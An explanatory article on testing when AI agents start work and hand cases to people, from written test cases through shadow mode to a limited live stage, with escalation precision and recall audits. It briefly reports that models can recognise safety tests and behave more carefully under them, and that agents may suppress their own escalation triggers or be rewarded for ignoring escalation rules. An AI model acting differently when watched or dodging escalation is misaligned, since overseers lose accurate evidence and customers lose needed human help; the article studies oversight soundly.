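# Testing when AI agents act and when they hand over to people, in a limited live stage before full rollout

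## What are trigger conditions, and what is a bounded production stage?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools over several steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Companies use agents to write code, deal with customer complaints and update records. Each agent needs trigger conditions, which are rules or learned judgements about when to start work and when to stop, ask or pass a case to a person. An organisation can test these conditions on past or made-up cases, and then on a restricted share of real work before full rollout. This restricted period of real work is called a bounded production stage, or limited live stage.

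The word "agent" has no settled meaning. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features: some independent planning, and actions over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and other programs in which the model does not control the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* is stricter, calling a system that follows a path fixed in code a "workflow" and only a system whose model directs its own process an agent. The difference mostly affects where the trigger condition is set. In a workflow, programmers write the handover point into the code, while in an agent as Anthropic defines it, the model may have to recognise that point itself.

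### One refund, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop lets the agent read orders, write to customers and pay refunds of up to £100. A customer writes that her coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank, attaches a photo and asks for her money back.

Software in front of the agent sorts incoming messages, labels this one a refund request and starts the agent. The agent looks up the order. The machine cost £240 and arrived three days ago, and the shop refunds goods that break in transit, so the customer seems to be owed a refund. But £240 is above the agent's limit, so instead of paying, it sends the case to a refunds clerk with the order, the photo and its reading of the policy. It also tells the customer that a person will reply by the end of the day. The clerk looks at the photo and approves the refund.

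The label "refund request" was a start trigger, which determines when an agent starts acting. The £100 limit was an escalation trigger, which determines when it stops, asks or hands over. Everything that happened once the limit applied, from the clerk's queue to the message that kept the customer informed, is part of the escalation path.

Start triggers get less attention than escalation triggers, perhaps because they look easy. Anthropic describes agents that begin with a user's command or a conversation with the user. A new database row or a time of day can also start an agent. A trigger can fire when it shouldn't or fail to fire when it should. A shopper who asks "could I return this if I bought it?" mentions a return but has no order for the agent to find. A customer who writes only "the tank is cracked, this is useless" never says "refund", so a crude filter will miss her message.

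A strict start trigger can also keep an agent away from most of the work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an agent on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Before the agent was involved, Alibaba separated standardised problems that it might solve from all other customer-service chats, which went to people. Of the 680,676 chats in the study, 5.8 percent were standardised problems.

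### Why an agent stops or asks

Most escalation triggers are of six kinds. The refund agent could meet any of them:

| Kind of escalation trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule on the amount or type of action | The refund is £240 and the limit is £100 |
| Low confidence | The photo may show a crack or only a reflection |
| Missing data | The customer gives no order number, and her email address matches no account |
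| Repeated failure | The payment tool returns an error three times in a row |
| Request outside the agent's remit | The customer says that the machine burnt her hand and asks for compensation |
| User who asks for a person or shows distress | The customer writes that she has explained this twice and wants a human |

Published lists partly overlap with this one. OpenAI's guide recommends bringing in a person mainly when the agent has exceeded a limit on retries or actions, or is about to do something sensitive or hard to reverse, such as authorising a large refund. UiPath's documentation, *Best practices for building agents*, lists missing data, tool failures, ambiguous decisions and exceptions to business rules. Both companies sell tools for building agents, and their lists are advice, without data on how often each trigger fires or how often it is right.

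The kinds of trigger condition differ in how a system can detect them. Ordinary software can compare a £240 payment with a £100 limit and block it whatever the model concludes. But such a rule covers only what its author thought of, so a £60 refund for a kettle that gave its owner an electric shock would pass. Low confidence has to be estimated, and the estimate can be wrong. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for how people and agents should share work, has the agent declare that it is abstaining and give a category, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or the edge of its authority, which helps the clerk who receives the case know where to look first.

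An escalation trigger can also sit outside the agent. At Alibaba, a separate algorithm monitored the agent's chats, and a human supervisor could take over at any time. Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 chats that the agent had handled under supervision. The algorithm called in a person in 44.1 percent of them because the problem was beyond the agent, and in 8.6 percent because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors stepped in on their own judgement in 12.3 percent, and the agent finished the remaining 35.0 percent alone. A person therefore took over about two chats in three, although Alibaba had already picked these chats as suitable for the agent.

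Those figures date from August 2024 and are a poor guide to what a current agent would need. The differences between the kinds of trigger may last longer. Wang and colleagues compared the chats with similar ones that people had handled throughout. Customer ratings showed no detectable difference after a technical escalation, but were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale after an emotional one. A trigger can pick the right case but fire too late. The emotional trigger tended to fire late in the chat, when frustration had built up, and the workers who took over then put in less effort.

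It can also pick the wrong case. A missed escalation is a case that the agent kept but a person should have handled, like the kettle. An unneeded escalation is a case that the agent handed over but could have handled properly, such as a £40 refund for a lost parcel that went to the clerk because the customer typed in capitals. To tell these errors from correct decisions, a checker has to judge separately whether the case warranted a person and whether the agent passed it to one.

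*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs that can check behaviour, defines escalation for customer service. A reply counts as an escalation if it transfers the user to a live person, opens a ticket for a human specialist, promises that a person will be in touch or links to immediate live chat with one. A phone number or general support address does not count, because the customer has to start again alone. Checking whether the agent escalated requires only its last reply, but checking whether the case warranted escalation requires the whole conversation.

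Unneeded escalations appear in the clerk's queue, where somebody can notice them. Missed escalations never reach the queue, so people have to look for them in an audit sample, a random selection of the cases that the agent did not escalate.

### What happens after the trigger fires

An escalation path has a recipient, a package of information, a waiting time and some rule for what the agent does in the meantime.

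The recipient depends on the work. In customer service it is usually a member of staff, while OpenAI notes that a coding agent hands control back to its user. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, adds that the handover process needs a backup route for when the first reviewer is unavailable. OpenAI's guide also uses "handoff" for a transfer between agents that involves no person, such as when a sorting agent passes a message to an orders agent.

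*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum the recipient should get. The list starts with the original task, word for word, and a summary of what the agent has done, what it tried without success and where things stand. The recipient should also get the reason for the escalation with its evidence, the saved state from which work can resume, and the agent's suggested next steps, labelled as suggestions. For the refund clerk, this would mean the customer's own message, the order, the £100 rule and a proposed refund of £240.

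Commercial products pass on some of this. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full email thread. The paper also notes that none of these examples tests whether the recipient understands the material. This gap matters because a clerk with thirty cases waiting may read only the summary, which comes from the system that got stuck.

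When an agent asks a person for a decision, it needs a time limit and a rule for what happens if nobody replies. In one of CHAP's examples, a support agent finds that a customer has two active orders but has mentioned cancelling only one. The agent asks a colleague a short question with set answers, one of which applies by default if nobody replies in time. A default suits this kind of question when a wrong answer is easy to undo. For a £240 payment, a safer rule would send the case to a second clerk after, say, four hours, and would never treat a missing reply as approval.

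Meanwhile, the agent may pause the whole case, continue with the parts that don't depend on the answer, or leave the case for good. At Alibaba, supervisors took over the chat and finished it. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a technical guide for developers, the run pauses before an action such as cancelling an order and continues only after somebody approves or rejects it. The handover path also includes what the agent tells the customer while she waits.

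### The bounded production stage

In a bounded production stage, the agent handles real work within set limits on users, cases, permitted actions or time. The invented shop might use all four, letting the agent handle cases from one customer in twenty, only for goods that arrived damaged, with payments of up to £100, for six weeks. IMDA recommends this general kind of gradual rollout, with continuous monitoring, because agents interact with a changing environment and nobody can foresee every risk.

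Alibaba's experiment is a real example of a bounded production stage. For 17 days, 302 of the 647 customer-service workers in the study supervised the agent, only on chats that Alibaba had classed as suitable. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves, as a comparison group. The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba rolled the agent out to all workers.

A demonstration, by contrast, does no real work, because the orders are fictional and no customer gains or loses money. At full rollout the agent takes every case meant for it, with no end date. Some limits may outlast the bounded stage. For example, the shop could keep its £100 rule for years. People use "pilot" loosely for demonstrations, bounded stages and full rollouts. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* uses the word more narrowly to mean limited production use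 with extra monitoring, which is close to a bounded production stage. When a company announces a pilot, readers may want to ask whether the agent acted on real cases and what it could not do.

Three related arrangements differ in how much the agent may do and what the organisation can learn. In shadow mode, the agent runs on real inputs and the organisation records its decisions without carrying them out. The refund agent would note "pay £60" while a clerk, who cannot see the note, settles the case. Shadow mode therefore comes before a limited live stage. The name is not standard, and GitHub's *Safe Rollout* uses "shadow evaluation" to mean that the system makes real changes, but on a disposable test target separate from the live one.

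In approval mode, a person must authorise each action the agent proposes. This is the first of four levels in IMDA's guidance. At the second level, the agent needs approval at significant steps. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. The refund agent with its £100 limit belongs to this level. At the fourth, people only observe the agent and may audit it afterwards. Approval mode can be the first part of a limited live stage because the work is real, but AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals.

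A canary release sends a small share of real traffic to a new version so that its results can be compared with the old version's. It is suitable when the shop changes the agent's model or instructions and already has a working version to compare against.

Each of these stages ends with a gate, a condition set in advance that the agent must meet before it gets more cases or more authority.

### Where the practice comes from

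Software companies have long released changes in steps. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the canary method as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change together with its evaluation. One reason to use it is that it limits how many users a faulty version affects. If a version that fails on 20 percent of requests serves everyone, users see a 20 percent error rate. If it serves 5 percent of traffic, the overall error rate is 1 percent. However, a refund agent that wrongly keeps a case instead of handing it to a person does not produce an error code the way a failed request does.

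The other model is medicine's silent trial, in which an AI tool runs on current patients in real time but clinicians cannot see its output. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) place this step between developing a tool and evaluating it clinically, when it influences care. Their tool used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its score for distinguishing these infants from the rest fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, the level of chance, in its first silent trial, largely because the new images came in a different file format.

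*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an evaluation of a chest X-ray tool in Britain's National Health Service, calls the same arrangement "shadow mode". Medicine has no agreed method for it either. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found that terms varied widely and that there were no formal guidelines.

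## What does a limited live stage show that earlier tests cannot?

A limited live stage is the first test in which an agent acts on its own decisions with real consequences. It can therefore show how customers respond to a handover, whether staff can use the information the agent passes on, and how the agent's actions change the rest of a case. An organisation can first run four cheaper tests: written test cases, replay of past cases, shadow mode and approval mode. These find many faults in the trigger conditions for a handover, and some questions about triggers need no live test.

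### Written test cases and replay

A written test case describes a situation and gives the correct decision. For the refund agent, the shop might write one request for £99, one for £101 and one from a customer whose kettle gave her a shock. The agent should handle the first and hand the other two to a clerk. The shop can run these cases in minutes and repeat them after every change. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so it makes sense to run each case more than once.

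*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes test sets of this kind for fields such as healthcare and finance. In one example, an assistant inside clinical research software should answer questions about the software but give no medical advice. A tester would ask it for a diagnosis and check that it refuses or redirects the question.

Written test cases cover only situations that somebody thought of. Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, prepared an alert for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a doctor orders normal saline for a patient in a certain subgroup, the alert suggests a different fluid. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tested the alert on 15 invented patients who differed in subgroup, trial arm and route through the hospital.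 The alert fired only for the two patients it was meant for.

The team also ran the sorting algorithm silently on 25 real patients. Four were missing vital sign readings. The records system had filled the gaps with zeros, and the algorithm sorted these patients anyway. The team added a rule that stops the process when a vital sign is missing, and the algorithm then sorted another 25 patients correctly.

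In replay, the agent works through past cases and the organisation compares its decisions with what people did. The shop could run last year's refund requests through the agent and count how many would have gone to a clerk with a limit of £50, £100 or £150. Replay works well for choosing thresholds and timing because the organisation can try many settings on the same cases. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026) used replay this way for P-WIN, an alert for children in intensive care who may soon deteriorate. The study varied how often the software recalculated the risk, the risk level that triggered an alert, and how long the software stayed quiet afterwards.

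A quiet period can do harm, and replay can reveal that too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined an alert of a type that many hospitals let staff mute temporarily. When the researchers added muting to their model, the alert's score for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it fell to 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. This is probably because patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alerts, and muting those also silenced the later alerts that mattered.

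Records of past cases, though, may include information that nobody had when the first message arrived, such as a clerk's note or a corrected address. They also show only what happened after the decisions people made. If a clerk asked for a photo and the agent would have offered a replacement, the record has no reply to that offer. Testers can use replay to judge the first decision on which the agent and the clerk differ, but not to find out what would have happened next.

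### Shadow mode

Shadow mode removes hindsight because the agent sees each case as it arrives, with whatever data the live systems supply at that moment. The organisation therefore learns how often a trigger would fire on the current mix of cases.

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of P-WIN at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026. P-WIN only calculates a risk, so it is not an AI agent, but its alert works like a start trigger because it signals when staff should begin. Every 30 minutes for 90 days, the software pulled each patient's data from the hospital's records system and estimated the risk. When the risk passed a level the team had set in advance, the software logged an alert that no clinician saw, then logged no more alerts for that patient for 12 hours. An alert counted as correct if the patient had an emergency,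 such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned breathing tube, between 1 and 24 hours later.

The trial covered 1,005 patients, 62 of whom had a total of 99 emergencies that counted for the analysis. P-WIN warned of 73 percent of these emergencies, and the hospital's existing rule-based alert caught 39 percent. The staff, who met every 12 hours to identify high-risk patients, caught 23 percent, although they were judging risk more broadly.

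In the earlier replay of admissions from 2021 and 2022, P-WIN had caught 80 percent. The fall to 73 percent in the trial may be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 64 to 81 percent. The replay predicted the alert rate almost exactly, with 0.20 alerts per patient per day against 0.21 in the trial. This was at the hospital where the developers had built the model. Replay did not predict the alert rate as closely for the kidney tool that Kwong and colleagues tested.

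The Philadelphia trial also exposed problems with the live data. Some requests to the records system failed, so the software had to use the last saved values. Eighteen runs took longer than the 30 minutes between predictions. Tweedy and colleagues want these problems fixed before clinicians see any alerts.

The silent trial could not show how nurses would respond to the alerts, only 4 percent of which were correct. They might check on the child each time, or they might start to ignore the alerts. But live use would make the alerts harder to score, because a correct alert looks like a false one if a nurse responds and prevents a cardiac arrest.

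Many silent trials leave people out even where they could include them. Most of the 75 studies in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the tool's output against what was happening to the patient at the time, and the studies included relatively little on how staff would interact with the tool. Lana Tikhomirov, who worked on the review, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical value.

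Shadow mode is also a weaker test of an agent that works over several steps. Suppose the refund agent would have asked for a photo, but the clerk apologises and offers a voucher. The conversation is now different from the one the agent would have produced, so its later triggers are tested on the clerk's work instead of its own. The shop can still show clerks the handover notes that the agent would have sent and ask whether they are clear, but reading a note with no customer waiting is easier than having to act on it.

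### Approval mode and limited live action

In approval mode, each rejection shows the shop where the agent and an experienced clerk disagree. The Emory alert similarly proposes a fluid, and the doctor can keep the saline order by giving a reason. Morrison and colleagues counted 1,378 alerts after the June 2024 launch, and doctors cancelled or dismissed 26.3 percent of them. No silent test could have produced that figure, but it doesn't show who was right. Finding that out would mean reviewing the dismissed cases.

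A high approval rate is also hard to interpret. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI systems that help keep online services running, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) list automation bias among the common failures, where a person accepts an uncertain diagnosis because it is fluent. They suggest watching for very short review times and reviewers who barely look at the evidence. The risk grows when reviewers have more cases than they can read.

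Approval mode is a weak test of escalation triggers in particular. A person sees every action, so a missed escalation does little harm, and a clerk may correct a refund without recording that the agent should have handed the case over. Customers also get slower service than they will when the agent acts alone.

Under limited live action, the agent pays the £60 refund itself, and nobody looks at the case unless a trigger fires or the case falls into an audit sample, so a missed escalation now affects the customer. When a trigger does fire, a clerk has to finish the work from the agent's notes while the customer waits. Alibaba's finding that ratings dropped after emotional escalations depended on customers going through real handovers. In shadow mode, Alibaba could have counted how often the emotional trigger fired, but there would have been no ratings from customers who had been handed over.

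The limits also restrict what the shop can learn. If the agent may pay only up to £100, the live stage won't show how it would handle larger payments alone. The shop will also learn little about its ordinary queue if its two best clerks take every handover during the trial. TechTarget's *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed*, a trade article without data of its own, argues that companies often run pilots in cleaner conditions than the business they are meant for, before anyone has settled who owns the output or which exceptions go to whom. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, which presents another hospital alert, proposes a first live stage that addresses some of these problems. After a silent period, the alert would go live bed by bed or unit by unit, with named recipients, a set response and rules for stopping.

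### Why the results change

The most familiar cause is that real inputs differ from test inputs. Customers send blurred photos, mix two complaints in one message and change their minds. In hospitals, the mix of patients, the equipment and the working routine can differ from the older data, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* points out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that language models can generally recognise safety evaluations as tests. A model that does so may be more careful than it would be with a customer.

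The agent's own actions are a second cause, which no fixed set of cases can reproduce. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service that slows down because a new release uses up memory. Restarting part of the service speeds it up for a while but doesn't fix the fault. An escalation trigger that depends on slow responses would then stop firing, just when an engineer should be looking at the release. The refund agent could suppress its own escalation trigger in the same way. If it offers a voucher and the customer gives up and stops writing, the case looks settled.

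People also adapt to the agent, which may take longer than a short live stage. Customers could learn that typing "human" gets them a clerk, or that claims just under £100 go through without much checking. Doctors can bypass a trigger without meaning to. The Emory alert depends on an order in the electronic record, so it does not fire when a doctor asks for saline out loud in an emergency.

A live stage can also show failures outside the agent, such as a payment provider going down or a supplier changing the format of its order numbers. Emory had to pause its trial from October 2024 to March 2025 because of a national shortage of intravenous fluids, which no one would have predicted from testing the algorithm.

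### GitHub's sequence for software agents

GitHub, a platform where programmers store and change shared code, publishes a sequence of steps for AI agents that work on software projects. The first two steps are forms of shadow mode. Suppose an agent reads new bug reports, labels them and closes duplicates. GitHub would start it in report-only mode, where it describes what it found and changes nothing. In the next step, which GitHub calls "staged", the agent also previews each change it wants to make, such as closing report 812 as a duplicate of report 809. The project's maintainers can then judge whether its decisions are reasonable.

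GitHub considers staged mode sufficient when the main worry is poor judgement, but it is too weak for problems that arise once the agent writes to the project. For example, two people might report the same bug within seconds of each other, starting two copies of the agent at once. Each copy sees the other report and proposes to close its own as a duplicate. A maintainer who reads one proposal at a time may find both sensible. If both are carried out, both reports are closed and the project loses track of the bug.

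The third step, shadow evaluation, is meant to catch this kind of fault, because the maintainers can see that both reports were closed in the disposable copy of the project. GitHub recommends this step for checking clashes between simultaneous runs, permissions, and changes that cross from one project to another. In the last step, the agent writes to the live project.

Two of GitHub's rules help with testing triggers. One is to save each decision when the agent makes it, because a team that reconstructs it later from logs may get it wrong. The other is to record who made each later correction. If a maintainer reopens a bug report, that is evidence that the agent should not have closed it, but a script reopening old reports every month is not.

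GitHub recommends this sequence but reports no results for it. The sequence goes straight from the disposable copy to direct writes, with no step in which the agent handles only part of the live work. A cautious team might add one, for instance by letting the agent apply labels for a month before it may close anything. The copy can't show how people react when an agent closes their bug reports. They might reopen them with more detail or never report a bug again.

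### Evidence before authority

As part of a broader argument about when an agent should get more freedom, Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that use language models to deal with faults in online services. They sorted the systems by what each did in its evaluation rather than what its developers hoped it would do later. Fourteen only gave advice, six could look for more information but change nothing, and two could make changes within tight restrictions. One of those two was evaluated in a user study and the other in test environments, so neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in real operation.

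The survey ranks tests by how much of the real situation they include, from fixed data through replay, a sandbox and shadow mode to a canary release with narrow, reversible actions. A claim about a system may not go beyond the level of the highest-ranked test the system has been through. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent should be allowed to act alone within limits only after repeated evidence from shadow mode and canary releases, however capable its underlying model is.

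Measured success at a task depends on how strictly the tester defines it. In OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 test cases, agents named the right faulty service in 76.0 percent of cases. They gave a verifiable chain from cause to effect in 61.5 percent, and the complete set of causes in only 20.7 percent. An engineer who relies on the first figure may restart the right service and leave the fault in place. Even a perfect diagnosis would not show that the agent's repair works or has no side effects. Testing that requires letting the agent make a repair.

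Zhao and colleagues say an organisation can also take back the extra authority it gives an agent. If the agent makes more unsupported changes, or the data it relies on change, it should return to shadow mode until new tests support restoring that authority. For example, if the shop replaced its order database, the refund agent would go back to only recording its decisions.

This position rests on reasoning rather than experiment. Only two systems in the survey could change anything, so there is almost no record of what happens when organisations follow or ignore the rule. A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes at any level of authority, and repeated trials delay its benefits. But the rule has a sound basis, because shadow mode can show that an agent would have made good decisions, while a canary release is needed to show that the outcomes were also good.

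### Could good offline tests replace the live stage?

There are good reasons to do most of the testing offline, on written and past cases, because live errors harm real people and live cases arrive slowly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without good evaluations discover problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, has reported that its support agents' offline and live results are correlated.

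The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, kept the opening of each and had a new model write the next response. From these responses, they estimated how often the new model would misbehave after release. A post on the method reports that, for GPT-5.4, it correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time when the rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

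That is a good result for a test that puts no users at risk. But to judge its triggers, the shop needs to know roughly how many escalations the agent will miss, not just whether the number will rise or fall. The 92 percent also leaves out smaller changes. The method regenerates the next response to an old conversation, so it has no record of how the user would have answered. It also needs conversations from an earlier deployment, so it works better for a new version of an agent than for a first release. OpenAI uses the method alongside its other checks before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

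*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and off-policy evaluation, a statistical method that uses past records to estimate what would have happened under a different decision rule. But those records must include some cases in which people followed something like the new rule. If the shop's clerks always phoned injured customers, its records can't show what happens to an injured customer who gets no call.

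An offline score can also favour the wrong agent. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, notes in *Why not just ship it* that ignoring a client's escalation rules can improve a performance figure while the client loses trust. An offline test that rewards the agent for closing cases without human help would have the same flaw.

Offline tests can settle questions about a trigger that depend only on the input and the rule, but they can at best estimate answers that depend on what somebody does next. For example, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* used past intensive-care data to calculate how many alarms a sepsis model would raise, and showed that silencing the model for four hours after each alarm cut the repeats substantially. It remained uncertain whether clinicians would accept that many alarms, and the study leaves that question to a live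 test.

For the refund agent and the hospital alerts, the questions divide roughly like this:

| Question about a trigger | Earliest test that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the £100 limit block a payment of £101? | Written test cases |
| Does the agent hand over a complaint about an injury? | Written test cases, for the wordings that somebody included |
| How many of last year's cases would a £50 limit have sent to a clerk? | Replay |
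| Does muting an alert hide later, more urgent ones? | Replay |
| How often would the trigger fire this month, and do the data arrive in time? | Shadow mode |
| Would an experienced clerk approve the payment? | Approval mode |
| Can a clerk finish the case from the agent's notes while the customer waits? | Limited live action |
| Does the customer stay and cooperate after the handover? | Limited live action |

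The answers near the top are easy to get but can go out of date quickly. A model provider may release a new version that behaves differently even though the shop's own code hasn't changed, so Zhou recommends rerunning the written cases after updates.

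## What should the stage measure?

A limited live stage should measure what share of the agent's handovers needed a person, and what share of the cases that needed a person were handed over. Both figures come from sorting every case by whether the agent handed it over and whether it needed a person. The stage should also record what happened to customers after a handover.

Suppose the refund agent receives 10,000 cases during its limited live stage. It escalates 1,000, and the clerks judge that 600 of these needed a person. The figures for the 9,000 cases it keeps are estimates from an audit sample.

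| | Needed a person | Did not need a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalated | 600 | 400 (unneeded escalations) | 1,000 |
| Agent kept | about 180 (missed escalations) | about 8,820 | 9,000 |

Precision is the share of escalations that needed a person, here 600 of 1,000, or 60 percent. Recall is the share the agent escalated of all cases that needed a person, here 600 of about 780, or 77 percent. Low precision wastes the clerks' time, and low recall means the agent decides cases that a clerk should have decided.

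### Why both measures are necessary

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models know when to ask for help. They left three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, such as a missing definition of "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". The model could ask a simulated colleague, who answered a question only if it was about one of the gaps.

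On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since replaced by newer models, had the same precision, 54.3 percent. But Opus asked about 61.2 percent of the gaps and completed 39.3 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 asked about only 22.7 percent of the gaps and completed 17.3 percent of the tasks. Precision alone would not have shown this difference. High recall can also mislead, because a model can easily get it by asking about everything. A model that needs 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent.

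*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which an agent investigated 60 possible frauds under a rule that passed doubtful cases to a person. The rule escalated two cases, and the agent had been wrong about both, so precision was 100 percent. But the agent was also wrong about 19 of the 58 cases it kept. If every case the agent got wrong needed a person, recall was 2 of 21, or about 10 percent. The researchers devised the rule after seeing these 60 cases, so it may do worse on new ones.

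Before the stage begins, the shop has to define which cases need a person. A case may need a person because the agent would get it wrong, or because the shop wants a person to decide it even if the agent would get it right. The £240 refund for the coffee machine needed a clerk's approval, even though the clerk changed nothing. If the shop counts every unchanged approval as an unneeded escalation, its £100 limit will look like a waste of time. The shop can separately measure how often clerks reject the agent's proposals above £100, and raise the limit if they almost never do. A complaint about an injury is a missed escalation if the agent handles it alone, even if the agent pays the right refund.

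### What the escalation rate leaves out

The escalation rate is the share of all cases that the agent hands over, here 10 percent. It is easy to count because no case has to be judged. In Contact Center Pipeline's *Moving AI Agents From Pilot to Production*, the consultant Reddy Mallidi writes that most contact centres begin instead with the containment rate, the share of cases that never reach a person, and count every such case as a success. He draws on experience rather than data, but the arithmetic supports his objection to counting cases this way.

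Suppose the escalation rate falls from 10 to 7 percent in the next 10,000 cases, and the mix of cases stays the same. The agent may have stopped making 300 unneeded escalations, which would raise precision to 86 percent and leave recall at 77 percent. Or it may have handled another 300 cases itself that needed a person, which would lower precision to 43 percent and recall to 38 percent. The escalation rate alone can't distinguish between the two. It could also fall because the mix of cases changed, for example if a sale brought in a lot of simple requests.

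A target for the escalation rate therefore rewards the agent for keeping cases it should hand over. Zhao and colleagues propose that tests of agents for online services count a well-judged escalation as a correct result. They also propose including faults whose true cause is not among the listed candidates, so the agent has to recognise that it can't find the answer.

### Auditing the cases that the agent kept

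*Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out that every action an agent takes includes a decision not to escalate. The agent kept 9,000 of the shop's cases, so it made at least 9,000 such decisions, and nobody has checked them. A closed case looks much the same whether or not the agent was right to keep it.

To estimate the missed escalations, the shop draws 300 of the 9,000 kept cases at random, and clerks read each one. They find 6 that needed a person, or 2 percent, which implies about 180 missed escalations among all 9,000. Recall is therefore 600 ÷ (600 + 180), or about 77 percent.

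Lawyers use the same method to check what software missed when it selected documents for a lawsuit. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) gives their term for the 2 percent figure, "elusion". A low elusion figure can sound better than it is. In this example, 98 percent of the cases the agent kept were fine, but it missed nearly a quarter of the cases that needed a person.

Six is also a small number, and another random 300 might have contained three or ten. The 95 percent confidence interval for 6 in 300 runs from 0.7 to 4.3 percent, which means between 66 and 387 missed escalations and a recall of roughly 61 to 90 percent. The shop should report this range along with the 77 percent, because missing one case in ten may be acceptable where missing four in ten is not. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), on estimating recall from samples, warns of serious bias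 when samples are small and the items sought are very rare. A shop that finds no missed escalations in its sample should not claim a recall of 100 percent.

Auditing the cases the agent kept is enough to estimate how many escalations it missed. To calculate recall, the shop also needs the number of correct escalations, as *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) explains. Here the clerks had judged all 1,000 escalated cases. If they had judged only a sample, the figure of 600 correct escalations would also be an estimate, and the range for recall would be wider.

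*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports an audit of this kind, on research papers instead of customers. The team had excluded 591 papers from its review of the field. For 122 of them, someone other than the person who had excluded the paper checked the decision, and 7 turned out to belong in the review. The team estimated that about 21 more remained among the unchecked papers, so it had kept 98.6 percent of the eligible papers its searches had found, with a range of 97.5 to 99.8 percent. It grouped the excluded papers by the 41 reasons for exclusion and checked at least two from each group, so that the audit covered the small groups too. An audit that oversamples small groups has to weight its results by the groups' real sizes.

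The team also noted that its audit could not count papers its searches had missed. Similarly, an audit of the cases the refund agent kept can't find customers whose messages never reached the agent.

### False starts and missed starts

For a start trigger, the equivalent errors are a false start, when the agent begins work nobody needs, and a missed start, when it fails to begin work somebody needs. The same table works with "started" and "did not start" as its rows.

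*ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured both errors in agents that read a user's chats and keep the user's timetable up to date. The false detection rate is the share of moments needing no change at which the agent made one anyway. The missed need rate is the share of moments needing a change at which the agent did nothing. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a false detection rate of 96.5 percent and a missed need rate of 21.9 percent. Nearly all the models likewise erred towards making unneeded changes. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to consider first whether a response was necessary, its false detection rate dropped to 40.8 percent. The chats were artificial, so the rates may differ on real ones.

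*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of agents that offer help unprompted, recommends first reporting how often users need help. If 2,000 of the shop's 50,000 messages are refund requests, a filter that never starts the agent is still right 96 percent of the time. The review also recommends counting false starts per hour, which is closer to what users notice than a percentage.

For timing, the review suggests setting a window for each case during which it would be useful for the agent to start, and then recording how early or late the agent was. This would also help with escalation triggers, such as Alibaba's emotional trigger, which came late. The shop could record the message at which each case first needed a person and the message at which the agent handed it over.

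Missed starts are hard to find for the same reason as missed escalations. A user can reject a poor suggestion, but when the agent stays silent, it gets no feedback on whether the user needed help. The shop can read a random sample of the messages that its filter sent elsewhere. It can also look for refunds that clerks paid by hand to customers whose messages the filter should have sent to the agent.

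### Weighing the two errors

HiL-Bench combines precision and recall into a single score, the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. That suits a comparison of models, but it treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. *PRISM* (2026) instead sets the threshold for starting according to how harmful each error is relative to the other.

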